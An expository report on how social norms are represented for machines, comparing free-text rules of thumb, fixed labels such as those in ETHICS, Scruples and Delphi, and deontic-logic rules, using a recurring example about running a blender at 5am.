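# Free Text, Fixed Labels and Deontic Logic as Ways of Representing Social Norms

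## What a record of a social norm has to contain

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how people should or should not act in some kind of situation. Researchers who want a program to judge or predict human behaviour have to put norms into a form that the program can process. They have mostly used three: a short sentence in ordinary language, a label from a fixed list, or a rule in deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The norm against noisy kitchen appliances before dawn looks like this in each of them:

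- As a sentence: "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."
- As a label on a described act: "running a blender at 5am", *wrong*.
- As a conditional prohibition: if it is night and someone within earshot of you is asleep, you must not run a blender. In symbols, Night ∧ SleeperNearby → F(RunBlender), where F reads "it is forbidden that".

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence as its example of a rule of thumb, meaning one free-text sentence that joins a judgment to an action. Converting it to the label or the prohibition requires some decisions. For the label, "rude" has to become "wrong", which is a stronger word. For the prohibition, somebody has to decide why 5am matters, since the sentence contains no mention of anyone sleeping.

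The three formats are used with different tools. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. It can take the blender sentence as written. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and usually learns how from examples that people have already labelled (its training data). Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet, often write the sentences and choose the labels. A solver computes what follows from a set of formal rules and facts, without learning from examples. Given the prohibition above, and the facts that it is night, that Ana is running a blender and that Ben is asleep next door, it derives that Ana is doing something forbidden.

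### What makes it a norm

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as social rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which can guide people even when no one has codified them. Cristina Bicchieri gives a stricter definition in *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Her definition covers situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. A behavioural rule for a situation of this type is a social norm in a population if enough members know that the rule applies and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it too. They must also believe that enough others expect them to follow it and may be ready to punish them if they don't.

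The rule against running a blender at 5am fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. A tenant who wants a smoothie at that hour doesn't make one because she thinks her neighbours also keep their blenders off and expect her to do the same. If she came to believe that everyone in the building used a blender at dawn, she would too. Toothbrushing, Bicchieri's contrast case, doesn't fit because people brush their teeth regardless of what others do.

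By this definition, a norm always holds for some population and some type of situation, so a record that omits either is incomplete. The norm is also separate from what its followers think of it. Bicchieri writes that many women who wear a veil may dislike it but still comply because each believes that the others expect it. A survey whose only question was "Do you think people ought to do this?" could miss that norm.

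*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) instead locates norms in society-wide patterns of approval and disapproval that people keep up because of precedent. To find out whether a building has a norm against noise at 5am, a researcher using this definition would check whether neighbours bang on the wall, while Bicchieri would ask the tenants what they think their neighbours expect. The two methods presumably agree for most everyday norms, but only Bicchieri's definition allows for a norm that nobody ever enforces, even with a frown.

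### The parts

Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of deontic logic, started from a simpler object, an order or permission that one person gives to another. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), he lists six parts: the character (ought, may or must not), the content (the thing to do or avoid), the condition of application, the authority (who gives the order), the subject (who receives it) and the occasion (the time it is for). He calls the first three the norm-kernel, and his logic covers only kernels, leaving out the authority, subject and occasion.

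Nobody issued the blender norm. In the book's opening chapter, *On Norms In General*, von Wright treats customs as anonymous prescriptions, for which the only candidate for an authority is the community itself, including its past members. So in a record of a social norm, the slot for an authority becomes a slot for the group that holds the norm.

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom break such statements into parts for a different purpose, to distinguish rules, norms and shared strategies. They would call "Residents must not run blenders before 7am, or they pay a fine" a rule. Removing the fine leaves a norm, and removing "must not" as well leaves a shared strategy, "Residents don't run blenders before 7am."

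Neither scheme has a field for how serious a breach is or for the norm's purpose. With these two added, a record may need seven parts.

The addressee can be one person or everyone who fits a description, as in von Wright's "Children under 12 must not work the lift". The blender sentence doesn't specify an addressee, and most readers will assume it applies to anyone who lives near other people.

The record's description of the act has to cover everything that a ban on an activity requires. Von Wright reads "Smoking prohibited" as ordering people who are smoking to stop and everyone else not to start. A ban on blending at 5am likewise applies to both continuing and starting, so a program that checked only for people switching blenders on would miss a blender that was already running.

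An act implies some of its own conditions, and a record can leave these out. An order to shut a window presupposes that the window is open, but an order to shut it *if it rains* adds a condition that the record must include. In the blender example, the record can omit the existence of a blender but not the hour. Conditions also depend on constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning machines, writes these as C(A, B | Y), meaning that A counts as B in context Y. For example, 5am counts as night in a block of flats, but as the middle of the working day in a bakery.

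A record of a social norm has to include its force (whether an act is required, allowed or forbidden) and how serious a breach is. Seriousness is easy to leave out once force is recorded. In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) took judgments that crowdworkers had graded on a five-step scale from very bad to very good, and mapped them to operators of deontic logic. "It's cruel to kill an animal" was graded very bad and "It's rude to laugh at others" only bad, but both were mapped to impermissible. This did not harm their project, which reversed norms to test whether models could adapt. However, a program that has to choose the less serious of two breaches would need the grades.

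The group can be as small as one person. In an example from *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (May 2026), a woman called Karli lets a machine share her prescriptions with her husband. The paper's formalism stores this permission among Karli's norms, so it applies only to her data. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) works with much larger groups, using the country as a practical stand-in for a culture, though it allows that a subculture or a wider sphere may fit better.

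Records of norms leave out the reason more often than any other part. Cheng and colleagues include the reason in one norm they list for Sudan, that guests should come on time to show respect for the host's preparations. A reader who knows the reason can guess when the norm doesn't apply, such as when the host has called to say that dinner will be two hours late.

Filled in by hand, the blender record might read:

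| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Addressee | anyone who lives within earshot of others |
| Act | starting a blender, or leaving one on |
| Conditions | an hour that counts as night; someone nearby asleep |
| Force | forbidden by default |
| Seriousness | slight |
| Group | English speakers in North America |
| Reason | the noise wakes people |

"By default" makes the norm defeasible, meaning it does not apply when further facts or a stronger rule count against it. An example is when a patient can only take liquid food and needs it now.

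Systems that enforce norms need more slots than these. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), a language model writes norms for a simulated society of AI agents, and each record has to specify roles and scenes, a trigger (an event, a time or a state), required and forbidden actions, what counts as evidence, and a path for enforcement and for appeal. An everyday norm about making a smoothie hardly needs an appeals procedure. But even everyday norms need the evidence slot, since a norm about sleeping neighbours is of little use to a machine that cannot tell who is asleep.

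### Reporting a norm and asserting it

In *Norms Language and Truth*, von Wright gives the example of a house owner who says, "You may park your car in front of my house." The owner may be granting permission, in which case the sentence is neither true nor false. Or he may be informing a visitor about the parking regulations, in which case it is true or false depending on whether such a regulation exists. Von Wright thinks that sentences with "ought" and "may" are generally ambiguous in this way. The blender sentence contains neither word but has the same ambiguity, since a tenant can use it to scold a neighbour and an anthropologist can use it to report a norm that tenants hold.

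A norm's wording may not show whether it is a command or a statement of practice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it does, but they classify their entry for Singapore as descriptive even though it begins "One must always address the eldest in the household".

A record of a norm has to separate how people judge a behavior from how common it is when the wording doesn't make this clear. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) gives each norm one slot for its evaluation and another for its prevalence. Eating on the bus has the values "omissible" (nobody has to do it, and it may be forbidden) and "rarely". Evaluation and prevalence can also conflict, as with cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible.

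A record of a social norm has to include the question it answers, because what is considered right can differ from what people are expected to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) reports on an experiment in which six language models from 2024 and 2025 read short cases about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each case ended in one of three questions: Is it right to report it? Do people report it? Do you report it? Four levels of severity, four of closeness and 27 wordings of each combination, each with all three questions, made 1,296 prompts. When asked what is right, every model favoured reporting in a median of more than 90% of answers, almost regardless of who had committed the crime. The figures for what people do were much lower and more scattered, and they fell as the relationship got closer. The models'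 answers about themselves stayed near their answers about what is right. For a burglary by a best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting is right and that people don't do it, so a record that reads "reporting a friend's burglary: yes" can't be interpreted without the question.

The experiment treats "Is it right to report it?" as a question about the injunctive norm, but psychologists use that term for what a group approves of. Someone can think that reporting is right and also that most people around her would hold it against her. Her answer therefore doesn't show whether the group approves, which is the central question for a social norm.

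This distinction became the subject of a public dispute in 2021 over Delphi, a model that gave moral judgments on acts its users described. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Delphi's builders, Jiang and colleagues, contrasted "people think abandoning babies is bad" with "abandoning babies is bad" and said their work dealt mainly with the first kind of statement. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that a model that gives moral judgments creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intend. It added that conflicting judgments are to be expected in a survey of opinion, but that a standard of conduct can't contradict itself and still be a standard. The objection seems right about the output, because a user who types in an act and gets back "It's wrong" isn't told that this is what people think, or which group thinks it. It seems weaker against the data, because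 a dataset can record who made each judgment.

### Norms stated outright and norms left in examples

People can also give a machine a norm without stating it. Suppose a crowdworker labels running a blender at 5am as wrong, but labels running it at noon, or at 5am in an empty building, as acceptable. A classifier trained on many such examples may label new cases much as the crowdworker would, even though no norm is written in the data. The three labels are also consistent with more than one norm. They fit a ban on waking people by any means, but also a ban on waking people with a blender, which would allow vacuuming at 5am.

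Kiehne and colleagues sort datasets by whether they state their norms. ETHICS and Scruples, two collections of labelled behaviour, leave their norms implicit. Moral Stories states each norm and pairs it with one act that follows it and one that breaks it, so Kiehne and colleagues could change a norm and work out the new labels. Under "Fat shaming is mean", one act counts as moral and the other as immoral. Under "It's okay to fat shame", both count as moral, and under "It's good to fat shame", the original labels are swapped. This can't be done reliably with a label alone, because you can't tell from the label which norm produced it.

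Leibo and colleagues use the term "implicit norm" for norms that people apply with confidence but cannot put into agreed words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation or exactly how much to tip. They class laws and proverbs as explicit norms. The two kinds can conflict, as on a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone expects drivers to go 75. When the people who follow a norm can't formulate it, a set of labelled examples may be the best record available.

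### Five tests for the formats

This report compares sentences, labels and deontic rules using five tests. Expressiveness is the range of norms, and of parts of norms, that a format can represent. Ambiguity is the extent to which competent readers can interpret the same record differently. A format has compositionality if the verdict on a new case, meaning the final evaluation of a particular act in a particular situation, follows from the parts of its records and how they combine. Checkability is whether someone can establish by a definite procedure that a record fits a case, or that a set of records contradicts itself. Information content is what new information a reader gets about a case from a record, and a norm statement that has none is a platitude.

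## Rules of thumb written in free text

"It is rude to run a blender at 5am" is a rule of thumb because it joins a judgment ("it is rude") to an action (running a blender at 5am). Forbes and colleagues call such sentences descriptive cultural norms, meaning they describe what ordinary people think of the action, whether or not that judgment is consistent with a moral theory.

A rule of thumb must also be self-contained and prompted by a situation, which is one sentence about something that someone does, wants or feels. The instructions to the crowdworkers who wrote the rules include examples of failures. For the situation "Telling my husband he shouldn't buy his dream boat", "Boats are expensive" fails because it judges no action, while "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" passes. "It makes them feel bad" fails because a reader who hasn't seen the situation can't tell what "it" and "them"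 refer to. "It's rude to point at people you don't know" has the right form, but it fails when the situation is about wanting to uninvite a friend from a wedding, because the two are unrelated.

The situation prompts the rule but is not one of its conditions. In lecture slides from 2021, Forbes and colleagues pair the situation "my roommate ran the blender at 5am" with the rule "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". This rule mentions people sleeping but not the blender or the time, and it meets the definition just as well as the shorter sentence about the blender.

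### Collecting 292,000 rules

Forbes and colleagues began by gathering 104,000 situations from four sources:

| Source | Situations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people admit to things | 32,000 | "I feel threatened by women prettier than me" |
| r/amitheasshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong | 30,000 | "banning my ex from my Spotify account" |
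| ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories | 30,000 | "Her husband surprised her on her birthday with plane tickets!" |
| Dear Abby, an advice column | 12,000 | "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home" |

The dataset uses only the titles of the forum posts and advice columns. A crowdworker who read the title about the Spotify account didn't see the post itself, which might have explained who was paying for the account. The dataset also leaves out the votes that readers of r/amitheasshole cast on who was in the wrong, so the rules aren't based on the forum's verdicts.

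Crowdworkers then wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. Each rule for a situation had to express a distinct idea, so a worker was not supposed to submit both "It's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned" and "It's responsible to do the chores you are assigned." Workers also had to avoid rules that were too vague or too detailed, and they could skip situations they found unclear or disturbing.

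The resulting dataset contains 292,000 rules, a little under three per situation, with an average length of ten words. About 260,000 of them have unique wording, but some of these express the same norm in different words, such as "It's bad to smoke" and "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes." In a later round, workers isolated the action in each rule and added categorical annotations, such as how much cultural pressure people feel about it.

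Forbes and colleagues describe the scope as the English-speaking cultures of North America, but the 137 workers were a narrower group. Of these workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) add in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that all the annotators lived in the United States and that the collection ran from November 2019 to May 2020. The sentences include neither the place nor the date of collection. Each is also one worker's report of a norm, so it can't establish that enough people hold the expectations Bicchieri requires.

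### Four rules for one punch

Forbes and colleagues use the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" to show that several rules can fit one event. They give it four:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The ban on injury and the permission to want revenge apply to the narrator, who threw the punch. The rules against stealing and betrayal apply to the friend. The situation doesn't mention betrayal, so whoever wrote that rule had to interpret the theft as a betrayal. The rule's wording also leaves unclear whom it applies to, since a reader could call punching a friend a betrayal too. A separate annotation in the dataset records whom a rule applies to.

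The rules also support different judgements of the punch. The ban on injury counts against it. The rules against stealing and betrayal help the narrator only indirectly, by showing that the friend did wrong first. The rule about revenge is a weaker defence than it seems, because it permits only wanting revenge, and the narrator took it. Someone can consistently accept all four rules and conclude that the punch was wrong, or wrong but forgivable. If she allows exceptions to the ban on injury, she can also conclude that the friend deserved it.

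Other sets of rules conflict more openly. In one example, a narrator asks her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex. One rule is that it's acceptable to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable, and another is that it's not right to tell someone who to spend time with. Both rules apply to the narrator's request, and they conflict unless asking is very different from telling. Forbes and colleagues deliberately keep both because they think such conflicts are what make up a moral dilemma.

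### Training a model to write a rule

Forbes and colleagues also trained models to write rules for new situations. They took existing language models, such as GPT-2 and T5, and trained them further on the dataset. For GPT-2, each training example is a single string that contains a situation, its annotations and a rule, with markers between them. The program splits the string into tokens x₁ to xₙ, which are words or pieces of words, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the whole string:

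p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. After training, a user supplies a situation *s* and the model continues the string with a rule *r*, one token at a time, which amounts to sampling from p(r | s). Some training strings left out the annotations or put them after the rule, so the same model could write a rule from the situation alone or one that had to match a given annotation, such as a judgment of "bad". None of the test situations appeared in the training data.

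Human raters found most of the rules relevant. But when Forbes and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model only on the dataset, without first pretraining it on general text, its rules were barely more relevant than rules picked at random. This suggests that the models got most of their knowledge about social life from the general text, and mainly learned from the dataset how to express it as a rule.

It is hard to say when a model has written the right rule. One situation in the Forbes and colleagues slides is "Paying off my husband's loans without asking". The crowdworker wrote that you should help your partner financially, and the model wrote that partners are expected to agree on how to handle the family finances. The first rule supports paying off the loans, while the second counts against doing so without asking. The speaker reasonably gave the model an A. His A for "It's ok to take part in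 a game of chance", which the model wrote for someone who had thrown all his bait into the water, seems generous. Automatic scoring doesn't solve the problem. The best model scored under 11 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text and gives 100 to an exact copy, although raters liked its rules.

A later paper, *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tested how far this ability extends by training two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write rules. It concluded that the models do well on a new situation mainly when the training data contained similar ones. This is a serious limit for norms, because situations that fall under the same norm can look nothing alike. For example, the dataset places both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" under respect for authority. When Mistral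 first had to name the moral category, such as care or fairness, its overlap with the human rules rose from 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The Moral Integrity Corpus

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied the format to conversations with chatbots and simplified the definition. Its rules of thumb must explain the basics of good and bad behaviour, contain a judgment and an action, and be general but detailed enough to understand out of context. The definition no longer requires that a situation inspire the rule, although workers still wrote each rule in response to a specific question and a chatbot's reply.

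Three chatbots of the time answered questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. For each question and reply, three workers each wrote one rule and then a better reply that was neutral or fitted their rule. The corpus has 38,000 question-and-reply pairs and 99,000 distinct rules. In one pair, a chatbot asked about illegal marijuana replies that it smokes to relax and that this helps its anxiety. The four rules for this reply are that using harmful substances is bad, that trying recreational drugs is okay, that breaking the law is wrong, and that you should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

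Workers also recorded whether the reply agreed with their rule. The marijuana reply violates the rules about harmful substances and the law, and agrees with the other two. The annotation connects each rule to the case, which the rule's text alone doesn't do. It still doesn't produce an overall verdict, because two rules count on each side and the corpus doesn't rank them.

Ziems and colleagues trained models to write rules for new pairs. Raters found the best model's rules as relevant on average as human-written ones, though nearly 28% of the model's rules were irrelevant. When a GPT-2 model trained on Social Chemistry 101 was tested on the conversations, raters accepted 64% of its outputs as well-formed rules, compared with up to 89% for GPT-2 trained on the conversations themselves.

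### Rules as probes of language models

Researchers now use rules of thumb largely to study language models. Galarnyk and colleagues gave 11 models 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101 and asked what share of people would agree with each one. Fifty workers had already answered the same question about each rule. The models' answers came closest to those of workers under 40, and for eight of the 11 models the closest income group was $75,000 to $100,000. But the workers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. This weakens the finding, because a model that matches a group is matching only the most common answer among people who disagree.

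In *SaGE* (2024), Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues derived rules of thumb from models' answers to moral questions. They had a language model reword questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus in five ways and put every version to 11 models. A language model then wrote the rule of thumb behind each answer, given only the definition and a few examples. A consistent model should yield the same rule however the question is worded. None of the 11 did so reliably, though all of them are now old. Bonagiri and colleagues redefine a rule of thumb as a principle that a model has inferred from its training data. Their method can't show that the rules are such principles, because another model wrote them after reading the answers, and a rule may fit an answer without having helped produce it.

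Two studies use the rules to set up experiments. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained three models on fairness rules from Social Chemistry 101 or on inverted versions of them, then had the models choose and justify actions in dilemmas. Training on the inverted rules made the models more likely to justify their choices by self-interest. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used the rules to find norm violations, selecting 450 situations whose rule was negative, and asked people how others would react. The raters often expected others to do nothing, especially strangers (about 60% of the time). Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted punishment more often than people did.

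### Why free text, and what it leaves open

Forbes and colleagues base their case for free text in the slides on two difficulties with norms. It isn't clear who should decide what the norms are, and abstract norms are hard to apply. Asking ordinary people to describe norms deals with the first difficulty, since no authority has to approve the list. Tying each norm to a situation and the people in it is meant to deal with the second. The slides also show what a language model could get wrong without such help. When given "Today my roommate used the blender at 5am! I was…", GPT-2 had the narrator express disbelief that this was allowed, then added, "It was so amazing." GPT-3 had the narrator bang on the door in one attempt and weep with joy in another.

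Free text is also easy to write and use, since crowdworkers need no training in logic and language models already take text as input. Another advantage, according to Ziems and colleagues, is that a rule explains why someone might object to a chatbot's reply, so a moderator with different values can see that reason and reject it. Nguyen and colleagues preferred rules of thumb to a dataset of labels because they see the rules as "executable policies".

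Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* that fixed answer options leave out the conditions on which norms depend. Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport, for example, unless the train is late. This is a good argument for free text but a weaker one for rules of thumb, since a ten-word rule has little room for "unless the train is late". Their data consist of 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme and the advice its guests gave. They also had to put some structure back before they could measure anything, so they used language models to reduce each piece of advice to a list of actions, marked as advised or not advised, and to decide which actions matched.

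The main objection to free-text rules of thumb is that their definition specifies what form a rule must take, but not which cases it covers, how much weight it has, or what happens when it conflicts with another rule. Someone who accepts "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" hasn't taken a position on whether the rule also applies at 6am, to a hand whisk, or to a tenant who lives alone in the woods.

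This causes practical problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Integrity Corpus to teach models moral judgment but decided not to train them to write its rules, mainly because a rule has no fixed answer and several rules may fit one situation. The results of Rai and colleagues suggest similar problems. Every situation they chose came with a negative rule that applied to the person acting, yet their raters found only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. Some raters may have rejected the rule, while others may have accepted it but excused the act.

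A defender of these rules can point out that Ziems and colleagues don't mean them to form a cohesive ethical system, only to express intuitions that help explain what a chatbot has assumed. This defence is fair if the aim is to describe opinion, but less convincing if the rules are treated as policies for a model to carry out. When Bonagiri and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep a human-written rule in mind, its consistency score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. But the model still had to work out what the rule meant for each question, and a different model could read the same sentence differently. People can also disagree about how a rule applies without misreading it. Two neighbours may agree that running a blender at 5am is rude but disagree about a nurse who makes a smoothie when she gets home from a night shift.

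## Fixed labels such as acceptable and wrong

A researcher who wants to count the opinions of neighbours who disagree about the nurse's smoothie has to give them a short list of answers instead of asking each for a paragraph. A label scheme is a function f: D → L, where D is a set of descriptions of acts and L is a short list of values, such as {acceptable, wrong}. The function assigns each description exactly one value from L. A dataset gives the values of f for descriptions that people have labelled, and a classifier trained on it extends f to new ones.

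This definition explains most of what labels leave out. Because L is short, very different acts get the same label. Running a blender at 5am and poisoning a neighbour may both be labelled *wrong*, with nothing to show which is worse. The norm behind the label, the group that holds it and the reason for it are also missing unless the dataset stores them separately.

D contains descriptions rather than acts, so two accurate descriptions of one act can get different labels. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested this on Moral Stories, whose acts a classifier had labelled with 99.8% accuracy. When he reworded the descriptions to hint at a verdict without changing the events, accuracy fell to 77%. For example, "throwing away children's clothes" became throwing away clothes that could have gone to poor children. When he changed a few words so that the correct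 label flipped, accuracy fell to as low as 51%, about chance. Fitzgerald used only 333 stories and decided himself which edits flipped the label, so the exact figures depend on his judgment. Still, a classifier that misses such edits has probably learned something other than the norm.

### ETHICS: clear cases only

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part has about 21,000 scenarios in which someone describes in the first person what they did. A binary label marks whether they clearly should not have done it.

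One label means "clearly wrong", and the other covers everything else, from kind acts to debatable ones. A tenant who writes "I ran my blender at 5am" has been rude, but she may not have done anything clearly wrong. If annotators disagreed about her case, Hendrycks and colleagues would leave it out of the dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues did a lot of filtering to build the ETHICS dataset. For the short scenarios, crowdworkers wrote one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) gives the example of painting a room red with Alex's favourite paint or with Alex's blood. Other workers then labelled the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. The long scenarios are Reddit posts with at least 100 voters and at least 95% agreement. The dataset also avoids divisive topics such as mercy killing.

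Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases in which people find a norm hard to apply. Some differences between groups also remain. The original labels came from annotators from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and Indian annotators matched 93.9% of the labels on the test scenarios. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes, but Hendrycks and colleagues take them as a sign of cultural disagreement.

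In 2020 RoBERTa-large, the best model on the ordinary test set, labelled 90.4% of the commonsense scenarios correctly, but only 63.4% on a harder set that Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered to make superficial cues less useful. They also collected about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts and checked whether models were less certain about these than about the clear cases. Given one post of each kind, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the contentious one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the other models did worse. This is unsurprising, since their training labels contained no information about disagreement. These models are long out of date, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses the labels, with ETHICS recast as a set of classification tasks.

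### Scruples: who is to blame

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, kept the kind of disagreement that ETHICS filters out. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from r/amitheasshole, where readers vote by putting an abbreviation in a comment, and a program extracted 626,714 votes. The five possible values answer the question of who is in the wrong:

| Value | Meaning | Share of votes in the development set |
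|---|---|---|
| Author | the person telling the story is wrong | 29.8% |
| Other | the other person is wrong | 54.4% |
| Everybody | everyone is wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody | no one is wrong | 8.9% |
| Info | the voter needs more information | 2.1% |

These values assign blame to people, which is different from evaluating an act. In one anecdote, the narrator opens the door to an insurance salesperson, says "Sorry, not interested" and closes it before the visitor can speak. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven voters chose "other", which Lourie and colleagues read as blaming the salesperson. But "other" could also refer to the friend, and some voters may have wanted only to clear the narrator. None of these readings provides a norm about closing doors.

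Scruples stores the vote counts as well as the winning label. In effect, f(d) becomes a list of probabilities, one for each value, that add up to 1. If 12 of 20 neighbours call the 5am blender wrong and eight call it acceptable, the list is (0.6, 0.4). These probabilities are imprecise when there are few votes, and the median anecdote has eight. If a community were evenly split, the share who call an act wrong in a random sample of eight would typically be off by about 18 percentage points, since √(0.25/8) ≈ 0.18.

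Predicting these shares raises a problem that single labels hide. As Lourie and colleagues point out, when an ordinary classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, this can mean that half of all people would call the act wrong. It can also mean that everyone would agree but the model can't tell which way. Their solution is to have the model output a positive number αⱼ for each value j. The predicted share of votes for j is

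αⱼ / (α₁ + … + αₖ)

where k is the number of values, and a larger total means that the model is more certain of the shares. Suppose there are two values for the blender. Outputs of (50, 50) and (0.1, 0.1) both predict an even split on average. With (50, 50), the model gives a probability of about 95% to the share being between 40% and 60%, so it is confident that people disagree. With (0.1, 0.1), it gives a probability of about 80% to the share being below 10% or above 90%, so it is confident that people mostly agree but doesn't know on what.

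Scruples also has a second part, Dilemmas, which records relative seriousness. For each pair of acts, five crowdworkers chose the less ethical one. All five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. There are 10,000 such pairs, but each act appears in at most two of them, which is too few to rank all the acts by seriousness.

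### Delphi: from a rule to a label

In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined a label with a few words of free text. Their model takes a description of an act and returns a short judgment, such as "It's rude", and a class: 1 (good), 0 (discretionary, meaning up to the individual) or −1 (bad). They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples they compiled from five datasets, including Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Scruples.

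Most of the examples started as rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues split each rule into its action, which became the input, and its judgment, which became the open text. The class came from a separate annotation in which a crowdworker had marked the action as good, bad or discretionary. For the blender, the conversion looks like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Before: rule of thumb | "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" |
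| After: input | "running the blender at 5am" |
| After: class | −1 |
| After: open text | "It's rude" |

Jiang and colleagues don't give the class for the blender example, but they use −1 for their other "It's rude" examples, such as mowing the lawn late at night.

Jiang and colleagues then rephrased the inputs to produce more examples. For example, they turned the rule that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason into a statement and a question, each with and without the situation that had prompted the rule. All four versions have the answer "It's okay". Social Chemistry 101 yielded about 970,000 examples, more than three for each of its rules, so the number of examples in the Norm Bank is much larger than the number of judgments that people made. They also used whole rules, along with automatically reversed versions, to train Delphi to agree or disagree with moral statements.

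Combining the datasets changed what some labels meant. ETHICS contains no open-text judgments, so Jiang and colleagues took them from a handwritten list and paired "I used the food with permission" with "It's good". The original label supports only the weaker claim that the act wasn't clearly wrong. They took the pairs of acts from Scruples but not the anecdotes, so they lost the votes on who was to blame.

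### How accurate was it?

Delphi's accuracy depended heavily on whether Jiang and colleagues counted "good" and "discretionary" as separate classes. On the validation set, its class matched the human label 80.4% of the time, or 93.5% when they merged the two. About two thirds of its errors were therefore confusions between "good" and "discretionary". They say the boundary isn't always clear, and give the example of eating apples, which is a good thing to do but which Delphi classed as discretionary.

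Three crowdworkers assessed each open-text judgment in a sample, and the majority found 91.2% of the judgments plausible (92.1% in the paper's first version). An automatic measure gave 94.6%, but it checked only whether the text was positive or negative, so "It's rude" would have counted as a match for "It's disgusting".

GPT-3, given 30 examples in its prompt, scored 49.9% on the three classes and 83.9% on open text. It trailed the other model by much less on open text, which suggests that part of its difficulty with the classes was in matching where the annotators drew the lines, rather than in recognizing what people disapprove of. Both models are now outdated.

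*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Discover ran an article headlined *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. That figure means little without the list of labels behind it, since merging two of the labels added 13 percentage points in the earlier results. The article also reports that Delphi had difficulty with unlawful acts. In it, Jiang and colleagues say that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

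The open text can correct a coarse label, but the two can also conflict. In one table of Delphi's outputs, wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party has the class −1 and the text "It's expected". The model also rated similar inputs inconsistently, with practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30.

### Mixed judgments and forced choices

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Zeerak Talat and colleagues object that many of Delphi's judgments aren't moral ones. Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. The word "should" makes such judgments easy to confuse with moral ones. The answer to "Should I do my homework?" may depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve or what the rules require, and only the last could make it an ethical question.

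Jiang and colleagues deliberately define morality broadly, as socially constructed expectations about what is acceptable, and they accept several kinds of answer to the same question. Marrying your own mother, for example, is wrong, disgusting, "not done" and illegal. This is a reasonable defence of the open text, where a reader can see which kind of judgment Delphi has made, as when it calls mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous". It doesn't work for the class, because a danger, a sin and an insult all get the same label, −1.

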